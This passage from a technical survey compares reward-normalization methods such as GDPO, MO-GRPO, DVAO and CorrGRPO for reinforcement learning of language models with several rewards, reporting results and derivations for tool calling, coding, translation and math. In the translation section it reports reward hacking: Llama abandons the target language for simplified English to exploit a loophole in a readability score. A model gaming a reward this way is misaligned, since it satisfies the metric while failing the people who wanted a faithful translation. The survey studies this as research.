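Liu and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct using tool-calling data and rewards from Qian and colleagues. Each run lasted 100 steps, with 512 questions per step and four rollouts per question. They trained each model five times with each normalization method and averaged the scores on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that checks whether a model calls the right functions with the right arguments.

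Zheng and colleagues later repeated the comparison with almost the same settings, again using five runs, and tested on a newer version of the benchmark. Jiang and colleagues used 16 rollouts per question and 500 steps, and rescaled the correctness reward to range from 0 to 1. They do not say how many runs they did.

| Study and model size | Accuracy, summed | Accuracy, GDPO | Format, summed | Format, GDPO |
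|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 1.5B | 30.18% | 32.81% | 76.33% | 80.66% |
| Liu and colleagues, 3B | 39.20% | 40.87% | 81.64% | 82.23% |
| Zheng and colleagues, 1.5B | 48.46% | 50.37% | 81.01% | 97.11% |
| Zheng and colleagues, 3B | 52.57% | 53.66% | 88.76% | 96.57% |
| Jiang and colleagues, 3B | 51.02% | 52.73% | 60.48% | 65.88% |
| Jiang and colleagues, 7B | 58.38% | 60.13% | 76.42% | 68.12% |

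GDPO's accuracy is 1.1 to 2.6 points higher in all six rows. None of the three papers reports how much final scores vary between runs, so a single row is weak evidence, but chance is unlikely to explain why three research groups found the same thing. Two of those groups were also proposing their own methods, so they had no reason to favor GDPO.

The format results are less consistent. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, almost all of the gain came from multi-turn conversations, where the 1.5-billion-parameter model's format score rose from 43 to 91 percent. On single-turn tasks, both methods scored above 99 percent. In Jiang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter test, the model trained with GDPO followed the format less often than the one trained with summed normalization.

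Zheng and colleagues also added a third reward, for reasoning in at most 16 words, and trained the smaller model three times with each method. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 50.0 percent for summed normalization and 50.5 percent for GDPO. But models trained with GDPO met the word limit 98 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for summed normalization, and followed the format 94 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent.

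### Mean-only GRPO never learned the format

Liu and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with mean-only GRPO as well, again five times. Its correctness reward during training rose about as high as GDPO's, but its format reward never improved. On the benchmark it reached 29.26 percent accuracy, slightly less than summed normalization, and 0 percent correct format. (The benchmark can credit a call that breaks the format, which is why the two scores can differ so much.)

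Liu and colleagues conclude that removing the division by the spread can make training unstable. The ranges of the rewards suggest a more specific cause. If one of four rollouts follows the format and all four have the same correctness reward, mean-only GRPO gives the well-formatted rollout an advantage of 0.75. If one call is perfect, the other three are entirely wrong and all four have the same format reward, the perfect call gets 4.5. Summed normalization gives 1.5 in both cases. Without the division, groups that differ only in format therefore affect the update much less than groups that differ in correctness. Groups that differ in format are also rare at first, because an untrained model follows the format less than 5 percent of the time.

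If this is right, a larger format weight might have fixed mean-only GRPO, but the experiment did not include one. The same division that helped here caused the collapse in the Dark Room experiment, where it enlarged a reward that the model could exploit.

### Coding with two and three rewards

For coding, Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B for 400 steps on 24,000 problems, with 16 rollouts per problem. The first reward was the share of test cases the program passed. The second was for staying within the length limit, and was given only if the program passed every test. In a second pair of runs, they added a reward for code that runs without errors. The table shows results averaged over four benchmarks.

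| Method | Tests passed | Answers over the limit | Programs with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.5% | 79.4% | 34.8% |
| Two rewards, summed | 60.9% | 12.3% | 21.0% |
| Two rewards, GDPO | 63.4% | 12.1% | 19.6% |
| Three rewards, summed | 61.9% | 15.5% | 14.2% |
| Three rewards, GDPO | 62.0% | 12.1% | 12.8% |

GDPO passes more tests than summed normalization when there are two rewards. With three, the methods pass equally many tests, but GDPO does better on length and errors. Adding the third reward lowered GDPO's pass rate by 1.4 points and raised that of summed normalization by 1.0. This fits the earlier calculation that each additional normalized reward reduces correctness's share of the signal, but the changes are small and the paper gives only one result for each setting.

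### Rewards with very different variances

Ichihara and colleagues tested rewards on different scales. They began with a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs. Their version had 50 options and three rewards. All three rewards reflected the same hidden quality of an option, but with random noise whose standard deviation was 10 for the first, 1 for the second and 0.1 for the third. The researchers also subtracted a tenth of the first reward from the second to make the two conflict.

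With groups of eight and five random seeds, summed normalization and mean-only GRPO learned the two lower-variance rewards slowly or not at all. MO-GRPO, which is decoupled normalization without the batch step, improved all three rewards and found better options sooner. The test suits decoupling because the high-variance reward is mostly noise and the best option is the same for all three rewards, so giving the noisy reward less weight loses nothing. With the style scores discussed earlier, the noise was in the low-variance reward, and decoupling amplified it.

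The translation experiments used language models with about 3 billion parameters. The accuracy reward was BLEURT, a neural network's estimate of how well a translation matches a reference. Llama-3.2-3B, when trained with summed normalization, stopped writing Japanese, which raised its readability score. In the published example, it answered with a simplified English sentence that scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy. The model trained with MO-GRPO answered in Japanese and scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 for accuracy.

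The English sentence had the higher summed reward, 1.56 to 1.09, so summed normalization correctly favored it under these rewards. The sentence scored well because of a loophole in the readability formula, and its accuracy score fell too little to offset the gain.

To measure quality independently of the training rewards, Ichihara and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare each trained model's translations with those of the untrained model. A score of 50 percent means no change.

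| Model and target language | Summed | Mean-only | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina, Japanese | 66.0% | 68.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen, Japanese | 53.0% | 69.6% | 88.8% |
| Llama, Japanese | 35.6% | 42.6% | 68.8% |
| Qwen, Chinese | 53.9% | 62.4% | 68.1% |
| Llama, Chinese | 33.2% | 28.3% | 71.7% |
| Llama, Chinese, loophole closed | 71.5% | 69.6% | 74.0% |

MO-GRPO leads throughout, but the judge may not be fully reliable. For Qwen in Japanese, MO-GRPO and mean-only GRPO had almost identical accuracy and readability scores, both close to the untrained model's, yet their win rates differed by 19 points.

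In the Chinese task, shown in the last two rows, Llama also learned to avoid the target language under summed normalization and mean-only GRPO. Before training, 15 percent of its outputs were not in Chinese. That share rose to 69 percent after summed normalization and 71 percent after mean-only GRPO, but fell to 6 percent after MO-GRPO. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for output in the wrong language, the share fell to about 1 percent with every method, and MO-GRPO's lead over summed normalization shrank from 38.5 points to 2.5. Most of MO-GRPO's benefit had come from limiting the effect of a faulty reward, and fixing the reward worked nearly as well.

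Ichihara and colleagues also tested fixed values in place of normalization within each group. They estimated each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on translation data from 2021, and normalized with those values throughout training. This also stopped the model from exploiting the readability score, and MO-GRPO did only slightly better. They infer that giving each reward a reasonable scale matters more than normalizing within the group, but warn that fixed values that suit one collection of texts may not suit another.

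MO-GRPO changed the model little when the two rewards conflicted. In an instruction-following experiment, one reward came from a model that tends to score long answers higher, and the other from matching the length of a reference answer. Summed normalization raised Qwen's score on the first from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered the second from 0.42 to 0.36. With MO-GRPO, the scores ended at 5.51 and 0.44. Ichihara and colleagues regard staying near the original model as the best outcome when both goals matter. But the scores would also barely move if the normalized rewards largely cancelled, in which case the training achieved very little.

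Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (*Two is better than one*, 2026) compared normalizing the sum of two rewards with normalizing each reward separately, using rewards that need no answer key. The first reward was higher when more of the sampled answers to a question agreed, with a small bonus for putting the answer in a box. The second, self-certainty, measured how confident the model was in each token it wrote. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems, with seven rollouts per problem and equal weights on the two rewards, and tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

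| Order | Best accuracy | Accuracy at step 280 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards combined first | 69.4% | 46.5% |
| Each reward normalized first | 73.0% | 67.2% |

They also measured how strongly each reward influenced the model's token probabilities. When they combined the rewards before normalizing, self-certainty had 10 to 20 times as much influence as agreement throughout training. When they normalized each reward before combining them, the two had similar influence. This is the most direct published measurement of one reward dominating another, and it comes from the training run that went wrong.

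Normalizing each reward separately was not enough to keep training stable. Both runs in the table also penalized the few tokens that most reduce the variety of the model's output. Without that penalty, accuracy under separate normalization fell from 57 percent at step 240 to 1 percent at step 260. The results come from single runs, and neither reward checks whether an answer is right. They therefore support the claim about scale but do not show what happens to a sparse correctness reward.

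### Mathematics with a length limit

The conflicting experiments all use two pass-or-fail rewards, one for a correct answer and one for an answer of at most 4,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues trained three models for 500 steps, with 16 rollouts per problem, and sampled 16 answers to each test question. The table gives accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the hardest of the five benchmarks, and average accuracy across all five.

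| Model | AIME, before training | AIME, summed | AIME, GDPO | Average, summed | Average, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 51.8% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 70.6% | 70.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 68.3% | 68.9% |

On AIME, both methods shortened answers but reduced accuracy, and GDPO reduced it less. With GDPO, the smallest model kept nearly all its accuracy while the share of its answers over the length limit fell from 91.5 to 6.5 percent (10.8 percent with summed normalization). Across the five benchmarks, GDPO's lead in accuracy is 3.2 points for the smallest model and well under 1 point for the other two. AIME has only 30 problems, so a gap of 6.3 points corresponds to about two of them. GDPO's advantage on length is more consistent, since it exceeded the limit less often in all 15 combinations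 of model and benchmark.

Part of the gap for the smallest model appeared late in training. Both methods nearly maximized the length reward in the first 100 steps, while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered, more fully with GDPO. After about 400 steps, correctness began to fall again in the run with summed normalization, and that run's longest answers got longer.

Zheng and colleagues used the same models, training problems, rewards and group size, but compared the methods after 50 steps. Their "joint" score is the share of answers that are both right and within the limit.

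| Model | Accuracy, summed | Accuracy, GDPO | Over limit, summed | Over limit, GDPO | Joint, summed | Joint, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 45.52% | 44.12% | 11.03% | 8.66% | 44.69% | 43.47% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 62.14% | 60.82% | 8.07% | 7.64% | 60.48% | 59.19% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 58.26% | 57.45% | 9.73% | 6.82% | 56.74% | 56.48% |

Here GDPO was less accurate on every model. It exceeded the length limit less often, but not by enough to get a higher joint score. After 100 steps on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, it was still about 1 point less accurate, and it now also exceeded the limit more often (1.5 percent compared with 0.7 percent). On the "thinking" version of the same model, it was again about 1 point less accurate but slightly better at staying within the limit.

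Jiang and colleagues reported far worse results for GDPO in May 2026. They trained two base models, which had no instruction training, and also tested decoupled normalization without the batch step. Their figures are averages over five benchmarks.

| Method | 4B accuracy | 4B within limit | 8B accuracy | 8B within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.78% | 90.41% | 33.31% | 94.28% |
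| Correctness reward only | 39.91% | 77.84% | 52.57% | 63.47% |
| Summed | 38.99% | 96.39% | 46.26% | 98.71% |
| Decoupled, no batch step | 38.75% | 96.23% | 45.42% | 98.84% |
| GDPO | 13.41% | 97.81% | 14.69% | 99.99% |

Both models were much less accurate after GDPO training than before it. The larger one solved none of the 2025 AIME problems. Its answers were almost always short enough but usually wrong. Decoupling without the batch step was within 1 point of summed normalization on both accuracy and length.

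DVAO, the method Jiang and colleagues propose, scored highest among the methods that used both rewards, with accuracies of 42.19 and 47.49 percent. In tool calling with the 3-billion-parameter model, DVAO beat GDPO by 3.9 points in the original tests but by only 0.6 points in tests by Zheng and colleagues. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Zheng and colleagues found it 1.7 points behind GDPO. Researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, which is one reason to be cautious about any single table of results.

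### What could explain the conflict

| Setting | Liu and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting models | Instruction or reasoning models | The same | Base models |
| Answers over the limit before training | 33–63% | 34–65% | 6–10% |
| Steps before testing | 500 | 50 or 100 | 500 |
| Problems per step | 512 | 512 | 128 |
| Groups with equal totals | Dropped | Dropped | No filter mentioned |
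| Random seeds | Not stated | One | Not stated |

Training length could explain why the first two columns disagree. At step 50, the 7-billion-parameter model was in the early dip that Liu and colleagues describe, with accuracy of 57 to 58 percent, down from 65 percent before training. In the 500-step experiment, both methods ended slightly above the starting level. GDPO may lose more correctness at first because it optimizes more strongly for the length limit, then regain it later. With only one seed, chance could also produce gaps of about 1 point.

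Neither explanation fits the collapse that Jiang and colleagues found. Their runs were as long as Liu and colleagues', and a drop of 25 to 30 points at two model sizes is hard to attribute to an unlucky seed. Starting from base models probably matters, because these models already kept most answers short. A group then often contains a single overlong answer, which decoupled normalization penalizes heavily. But the version without the batch step applies the same penalties and did not collapse, which suggests that the batch step, or how it was programmed, caused the collapse.

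That is puzzling because the batch step as published only changes the overall scale of the advantages, which AdamW largely cancels. In tool calling, Jiang and colleagues found the opposite. Their 7-billion-parameter model reached 60.13 percent accuracy with the batch step and 44.25 percent without it, which was lower than its 47.83 percent before training. Liu and colleagues also report that runs without the step sometimes fail.

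One possible cause is how verl, the library that Jiang and colleagues built on, implements the step. As described earlier, verl averages over tokens, so the average is generally not zero. For example, two groups might each contain 16 wrong answers. In the first, 15 answers have 800 tokens, roughly the average length at the start of these experiments, and one has 8,000. In the second, all 16 have 800.

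| Wrong answers | Before the batch step | Normalized over rollouts | Normalized over tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1: short (15 rollouts) | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Group 1: overlong (one rollout) | −3.75 | −5.39 | −1.76 |
| Group 2: short (16 rollouts) | 0 | 0 | 0.49 |

The token version reinforces all 31 short wrong answers, including 16 that should provide no signal. A model trained this way would drift towards short, wrong answers like those the collapsed models produced. The other experiments could avoid this drift, because filtering would remove the second group, and tool calls are short enough that the average should stay closer to zero.

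This remains a hypothesis. Jiang and colleagues do not specify how their GDPO baseline computes the batch average, and their discussion of the training curves does not mention GDPO. When they varied the accuracy weight from 0.1 to 0.9 for the 4-billion-parameter model, GDPO's results fluctuated without a clear pattern, which is consistent with either an unstable implementation or an unstable method. The token average is also not sufficient to cause a collapse, because Zheng and colleagues describe the same kind of masked batch step for their GDPO baseline, and that baseline did not collapse within 100 steps of filtered training.

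The missing filter could also have hurt training, because the batch step enlarges the remaining advantages when most groups provide no signal. Separating these causes would require training the same base model with either averaging over rollouts or averaging over tokens, each with and without filtering, using several seeds for each combination.

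## Whether lost distinctions explain the training results

Liu and colleagues attribute GDPO's better results to finer distinctions: it gives more combinations of rewards their own advantages, which makes the training signal more precise. No published experiment isolates this effect, and GDPO differs from summed normalization in other ways that could produce the same results. There are four possible explanations:

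- GDPO distinguishes answers that summed normalization treats alike.
- GDPO gives more weight to rewards that vary little within a group.
- GDPO changes the size of the advantages in one group relative to another.
- The batch step rescales the advantages and keeps training stable.

### Counting distinct advantages

Producing more distinct advantages does not always improve training. Mean-only GRPO produces more of them than summed normalization, but in Liu and colleagues' tool-calling experiment, the model trained with it was slightly less accurate and never learned the format.

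A count of distinct values also rises when the extra values are meaningless. Suppose a developer adds a random number between 0 and 0.001 to every total reward before normalizing. Almost no two rollouts in a group would then tie, and the count would exceed GDPO's, but the new differences would carry no information about the answers. In a group whose totals were equal, dividing by the standard deviation would turn the random numbers into advantages as large as those from real reward differences. Similarly, *BalCapRL* proves that decoupling retains information that summing discards, but doesn't show that this information is useful.

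Experiments by Olaleye and colleagues, who trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call tools with rewards for accuracy and format, allow a rough test. GDPO's lead in distinct advantages widens as groups grow, so if lost distinctions explain the training results, its lead in reward should widen too. The reward lead did not widen. With groups of 4, 8 and 16, the weighted reward averaged over training was 0.986, 1.000 and 1.013 for summed normalization, and 0.985, 1.003 and 1.011 for GDPO. The test is weak because the trainer gave the format reward only when accuracy was above zero, so a well-formatted answer with no accuracy could not tie with a right answer in the wrong format.

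### DVAO makes no new distinctions within a group

DVAO, the method of Jiang and colleagues, gives each normalized reward zᵢₖ the weight

wₖσₖ / S, where S = w₁σ₁ + w₂σ₂ + … is the weighted sum of the spreads

Since zᵢₖ = dᵢₖ / σₖ, where dᵢₖ is the distance from the group mean, σₖ cancels and the advantage becomes

Aᵢ = (w₁dᵢ₁ + w₂dᵢ₂ + …) / S = (total reward of rollout i − group mean of the totals) / S

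Summed normalization has the same numerator as DVAO but divides it by σ, the spread of the total reward. Each method uses one denominator for the whole group, so DVAO ranks the rollouts as summed normalization does and keeps the ratios between their advantages. Rollouts with equal totals still receive equal advantages under DVAO.

The two groups of two answers also still get the same advantages. With totals of 0 and 1, one reward is active, S is 0.7071, and the advantages are −0.7071 and 0.7071. With totals of 0 and 2, both rewards are active, so S and the distances from the mean both double, and the advantages stay the same.

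Even so, DVAO scored higher than GDPO in Jiang and colleagues' mathematics tests. Their GDPO runs had collapsed, so the comparison with summed normalization is more informative. DVAO beat summed normalization by 1 to 3 points in mathematics and about 5 points in tool calling. Finer distinctions within a group cannot explain this lead, so unless it is due to chance or tuning, it comes from the size of each group's advantages.

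DVAO also shows why counting sets of advantages is misleading. For four rollouts and two equally weighted pass-or-fail rewards, it produces 11 sets, compared with 7 for summed normalization and 14 for GDPO. The four sets it adds to summed normalization's 7 are rescaled copies of other sets.

### More weight for low-spread rewards

Decoupling divides each reward's weight wₖ by σₖ, the reward's spread within the group. Olaleye and colleagues prove that, if these spreads are treated as constants, GDPO raises the expected sum of rewards under the new weights on each prompt. It therefore optimizes a different objective from the developer's weighted total.

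The difference in range between the rewards could explain much of the improvement in tool calling. Correctness has a wider range than format, and decoupling cancels that difference, so it should help format most. GDPO led on format in all four comparisons by Liu and colleagues and by Zheng and colleagues. Jiang and colleagues had already removed most of the imbalance by rescaling the correctness reward, and GDPO led on format in only one of their two comparisons. It still led on accuracy in both, so the difference in range is not the whole explanation.

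The best evidence for this explanation comes from translation experiments by Ichihara and colleagues, in which rescaling each reward by a fixed amount worked nearly as well as normalizing it within every group. Fixed rescaling changes the balance between rewards but, unlike decoupling, cannot adapt to the other answers in a group.

More weight for low-spread rewards can also do harm, and Verma blames it for the failed search-agent runs.

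### Correlated rewards and the size of the update

The spread of a total depends on how the rewards vary together. For two rewards with equal weights and a correlation of ρ,

σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂

If the rewards conflict, ρ is negative and the total varies less. Summed normalization then divides by a smaller number, so the same lead in total reward produces a larger advantage.

The table shows three groups of eight rollouts. In each group, four rollouts earn the correctness reward and four earn the format reward. The number that earn both is one, two or three, depending on the group, and the same number earn neither. The mean total reward is always 1, so a rollout that earns both rewards is always 1 point above the mean. The last four columns give that rollout's advantage, with weights of 1 and no batch step. CorrGRPO is described below.

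| Correlation | Spread of the total | Summed | Decoupled | DVAO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.53 | 1.87 | 1.87 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.76 | 1.32 | 1.87 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 1.08 | 1.87 | 0.94 | 0.58 |

Under summed normalization, the best answer's advantage is 73 percent larger at a correlation of −0.5 than at 0.5. The group's total signal stays the same, because the squared advantages always add up to G − 1, which is 7 here. At −0.5, the six answers that earn one reward get an advantage of zero, so the best and worst answers account for the entire sum.

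*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) warns that conflicting rewards can push the shared denominator toward zero and amplify noise. Suppose four answers have correctness rewards of (1, 1, 0, 0) and brevity scores of (0.01, 0, 1, 1). The totals are 1.01, 1, 1 and 1. Normalizing the sum gives the first answer 1.5 and the others −0.5 each, because of a brevity difference of 0.01. Decoupled normalization gives about 0.009, −0.009, 0 and 0, since the two rewards almost cancel. This avoids amplifying the noise but leaves almost no signal for correctness.

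Jiang and colleagues prove three propositions about these sizes. They divide by G when computing the spread, so the average squared advantage in an active group is exactly 1 under summed normalization. Their first proposition is that the average under decoupled normalization never exceeds 1 if the weights add up to 1. For two equally weighted rewards, it is (1 + ρ)/2. This limit doesn't always hold for GDPO's usual weights of 1 and 1, which make the average four times as large, so it exceeds 1 whenever ρ is above −0.5.

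The second proposition is that no rollout's DVAO advantage is larger in absolute value than its advantage under summed normalization. The two advantages have the same numerator, but DVAO divides it by the sum of the weighted rewards' spreads, while summed normalization divides it by the spread of their sum, which cannot be larger. The two are equal only when all active rewards are perfectly positively correlated. If two active rewards have equal weighted spreads, DVAO's advantages are √((1 + ρ)/2) times as large, which is 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 0.5 at a correlation of −0.5. DVAO therefore gives less influence to groups whose rewards conflict than summed normalization does.

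The third proposition gives the effect of a small change in one reward on a rollout's DVAO advantage:

(wₖ/S) × (1 − 1/G − Aᵢzᵢₖ/G)

Jiang and colleagues say that DVAO takes all the goals into account because its response to each one depends on the overall advantage Aᵢ. But the same is true of summed normalization, since differentiating its formula gives (wₖ/σ) × (1 − 1/G − Aᵢ²/G), where Aᵢ is the summed advantage.

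Smaller advantages did not consistently slow training. Under Jiang and colleagues' weights, DVAO and decoupling without the batch step both produce smaller advantages than summed normalization. Yet in the mathematics experiments, answers lengthened fastest with DVAO and slowest with decoupling without the batch step.

### CorrGRPO

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the numerator, the total reward minus its mean, and changes only the denominator. It replaces the spread of the total with the square root of the sum of all pairwise correlations, including each active reward's correlation of 1 with itself. For two active rewards with correlation ρ, this is √(2 + 2ρ). A reward with a wide range therefore no longer controls the denominator. In one of the paper's three-reward examples, a single reward accounts for 91 percent of the variance of the total, although it correlates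 little with the other two.

The advantages still grow when rewards conflict, as the table shows. CorrGRPO removes the influence of each reward's scale on the denominator. The raw rewards keep their scale in the numerator, so the signs, order and ratios of the advantages within a group match those of summed normalization.

Hu and colleagues trained four coding models with seven rewards, including ones for code that passes all tests, runs without errors and runs fast. The table gives the average share of problems solved on four benchmarks.

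| Model size | Summed | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 25.96% | 25.95% | 28.05% |
| 1.5B | 35.59% | 35.40% | 36.39% |
| 3B | 43.29% | 43.41% | 45.56% |
| 7B | 47.28% | 48.88% | 51.49% |

GDPO scored within 0.2 points of summed normalization on three of the four models, even though summing seven rewards hides many distinctions that GDPO could recover. CorrGRPO recovers none of these distinctions within a group, yet it scored higher than both methods at every model size.

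CorrGRPO's lead may have little to do with correlation. When only one reward varies within a group, the denominator is 1 and CorrGRPO is identical to mean-only GRPO. It therefore does not enlarge small differences in an auxiliary reward when every answer is wrong and no other reward varies. Hu and colleagues did not include a mean-only run, which could have shown how much of the gain comes from not dividing by the standard deviation.

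One of their own analyses suggests that the correlation adjustment can be small. They trained a model to write programs with two rewards, one for running without errors and one for passing all tests. The share of programs that ran stayed near 94 percent, while the share that passed rose from 36 to 54 percent. Their formula puts the correlation between the rewards at about 0.19 at the start of that rise and 0.27 at the end, an increase that changes the denominator by only 3 percent.

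The coding runs also penalized drift from a reference model. CorrGRPO often makes the advantages smaller but leaves the penalty unchanged, so the penalty has more influence. This is another possible cause of the higher scores.

Hu and colleagues also used the correlation formula for the last denominator in GDPO. This multiplies all the advantages in a batch by the same number, which should matter little with AdamW, yet the 7-billion-parameter model's average fell from 48.88 to 48.21 percent. The paper reports no repeated runs, but this difference may give a rough idea of the noise in the scores.

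### Whitened Advantage Summation

Olaleye and colleagues have a different concern, that adding normalized length and format rewards counts their shared variation twice if the two rise and fall together. Their method, Whitened Advantage Summation, normalizes each reward over the whole batch. It then whitens the normalized rewards, which makes them uncorrelated, before weighting and adding them. It finishes with a batch step like GDPO's.

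For two rewards with weights a and b, where a is the larger, whitening changes the weights to

(a + b) / (2√(1 + ρ)) ± (a − b) / (2√(1 − ρ))

with the plus sign for the reward with weight a and the minus sign for the other. If the weights are equal, they remain equal. If they differ, the smaller one becomes negative once the correlation exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²), and training then discourages that reward. For weights of 1 and 0.3, the limit is 0.55. At a correlation of 0.98, the new weights are 2.94 and −2.01.

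This happened in an experiment on grade-school math, where only correct answers could earn the format reward and the format and accuracy rewards were almost identical at first. The format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy rose to 0.81. With GDPO, both rewards rose to 0.86.

The tool-calling experiments used two, three and four rewards. The training reward is the weighted total averaged over all steps, and its maximum is 1.5, 1.8 or 2.0 depending on the number of rewards. Held-out accuracy is scored from 0 to 1 on new prompts, with partial credit.

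| Rewards | Training, summed | Training, GDPO | Training, whitened | Held-out, summed | Held-out, GDPO | Held-out, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.986 | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.479 | 0.474 | 0.457 |
| 3 | 1.013 | 1.089 | 1.130 | 0.397 | 0.446 | 0.438 |
| 4 | 1.116 | 1.257 | 1.306 | 0.519 | 0.516 | 0.486 |

GDPO's lead in training reward over summed normalization grew with the number of rewards, which fits the claim that GDPO preserves finer distinctions between answers. But adding rewards also changed what the model was trained to do, and with four rewards GDPO's lead disappeared on new prompts. With three rewards, the seven runs that used summed normalization varied widely in held-out accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.076.

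Olaleye and colleagues tested whitening and batch-level normalization separately only with two rewards. On the same three seeds, training reward was 0.986 with GDPO, 0.972 with the full method and 0.965 with batch-level normalization alone. Repeating a run with the same seed changed the result by about 0.006. The ablation is therefore weak evidence that batch-level normalization, not whitening, caused the full method's shortfall against GDPO.

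It is unclear why the full method earned more training reward with three and four rewards. Whitening shifts weight towards accuracy, and batch-level normalization gives a signal even to groups in which every answer scored the same. GDPO may also waste part of its signal on tiny length differences, since the length reward ranged only from 0.61 to about 0.76 among answers that earned it.

### Why the size of each group's update could matter

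Even with a single reward, dividing by the spread can improve training without changing the ranking of any answers. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains this through curvature, which measures how quickly the slope of the training objective changes as the parameters change. A step that is safe where curvature is low can overshoot where it is high.

They prove that for a right-or-wrong reward with success rate p, the curvature for a prompt is at most proportional to the reward's variance, p(1 − p). They also prove that, close to the current parameters, the curvature has an upper bound proportional to the spread. Dividing by the spread therefore gives larger steps to prompts whose curvature has a smaller upper bound. A prompt with a 2 percent success rate has a spread of 0.14, compared with 0.5 at 50 percent, so the division scales its update by a factor 3.6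 times as large.

The proofs cover a simplified model with exact gradients and one right answer per question. In practice, the results depended on the prompts. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on harder grade-school problems had an accuracy of 87.1 percent when dividing by each group's spread, 85.3 percent with one spread for the whole batch and 84.2 percent with mean-only GRPO. The difference emerged between steps 100 and 300, when success rates had come to vary more across prompts.

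A 7-billion-parameter model that already solved 68 percent of its training problems showed no clear difference, with scores of 85.9, 85.4 and 86.1 percent. Ge and colleagues point out that in groups of eight, dividing by the spread can weight one active prompt at most 1.5 times as heavily as another. AdamW cancels out any factor that all prompts share, and the few unsolved prompts were similar to one another.

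With several rewards, decoupling might work similarly by adjusting the step for each reward separately. The proofs do not cover this case. They assume a single right answer, but many different answers can earn a format reward. The proofs also leave out sampling noise. The lower bound on noise in *RAGEN-2* grows as the spread shrinks, so the groups that could safely take larger steps also have the least reliable updates. Halving a group's spread quadruples the bound, and because the bound is inversely proportional to the number of rollouts, keeping it the same takes four times as many rollouts.

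### The batch step

Batch-wise normalization, as published, applies one scale to the whole batch, so it cannot add distinctions between answers. If GDPO beats summed normalization only with this step, finer distinctions alone do not explain its advantage.

Jiang and colleagues found mixed results. Decoupling needed the step in tool calling with the 7-billion-parameter model, but in mathematics, training with decoupling collapsed when the step was included. In tool calling with the 3-billion-parameter model, decoupling beat summed normalization with or without the step, and was slightly more accurate without it, at 53.5 percent. Jiang and colleagues did not add the step to summed normalization, so its effect there is unknown.

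### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

Each explanation calls for a run that changes one thing and leaves the rest alone.

| Explanation | Comparison needed | Closest published experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Finer distinctions | GDPO against a version that averages the advantages of rollouts with equal totals in each group | None |
| More weight for low-spread rewards | GDPO against summed normalization with fixed weights, set to GDPO's average wₖ/σₖ | Ichihara and colleagues' fixed rescaling, in translation only |
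| Update size | Summed normalization against a version that gives each group's advantages the same spread as GDPO's | DVAO and CorrGRPO, which change group sizes in other ways |
| Batch step | Summed and decoupled normalization, each with and without the step | Jiang and colleagues, without the summed version that has the step |

The averaging run would be the most direct test of Liu and colleagues' claim, because it would restore the ties that GDPO breaks within a group while keeping most of GDPO's other effects. If it trained as well as GDPO, breaking those ties would not be the cause of GDPO's lead. Averaging also slightly shrinks the spread of advantages within a group, so the run should rescale them to their original size.

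No paper reports all four comparisons, or even the averaging test alone. Olaleye and colleagues have not run two further controls that they name for their method with three or more rewards: batch-level normalization without whitening, and fixed weights equal to the whitened ones.

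## Weights and conditions that put correctness first

Developers usually want a right answer to count for more than a short or tidy one. They can give correctness a larger weight, grant the other rewards only to right answers, or change how training combines the separate advantages.

### What a weight controls

Under summed normalization, a reward's influence on the advantages depends on its weight multiplied by its spread. Decoupled normalization first gives every active reward a spread of 1, so only the weight matters. The table shows each reward's correlation with the advantage when correctness has weight 2 and format has weight 1, assuming very large groups and independent rewards.

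| Success rates | Correctness, summed | Format, summed | Correctness, decoupled | Format, decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness 5%, format 60% | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Correctness 30%, format 95% | 0.97 | 0.23 | 0.89 | 0.45 |

When right answers are rare, format has more influence than correctness under summed normalization, even though correctness has twice the weight. Under decoupled normalization, these weights have the same effect whether or not right answers are rare.

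Summing rewards before normalization makes it easier to find weights that always rank a right answer above a wrong one, because the answer with the higher total also gets the higher advantage. *AWM* (2026) uses this to train an agent that answers questions about long documents. Its rewards always rank a right answer above a wrong one, even if the wrong one left useful notes in the agent's working memory. If the rewards are pass-or-fail, correctness only needs a larger weight than all the other rewards combined.

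Decoupled normalization needs a wider margin between the weights. With one pass-or-fail auxiliary reward, the correctness weight must be more than 1.51 times the auxiliary weight in groups of eight, and more than 2.07 times in groups of 16. These multiples are the largest possible ratios of the correctness reward's spread to the auxiliary reward's spread. For a graded style score, no fixed weight is enough, because the spread of the scores can be arbitrarily small.

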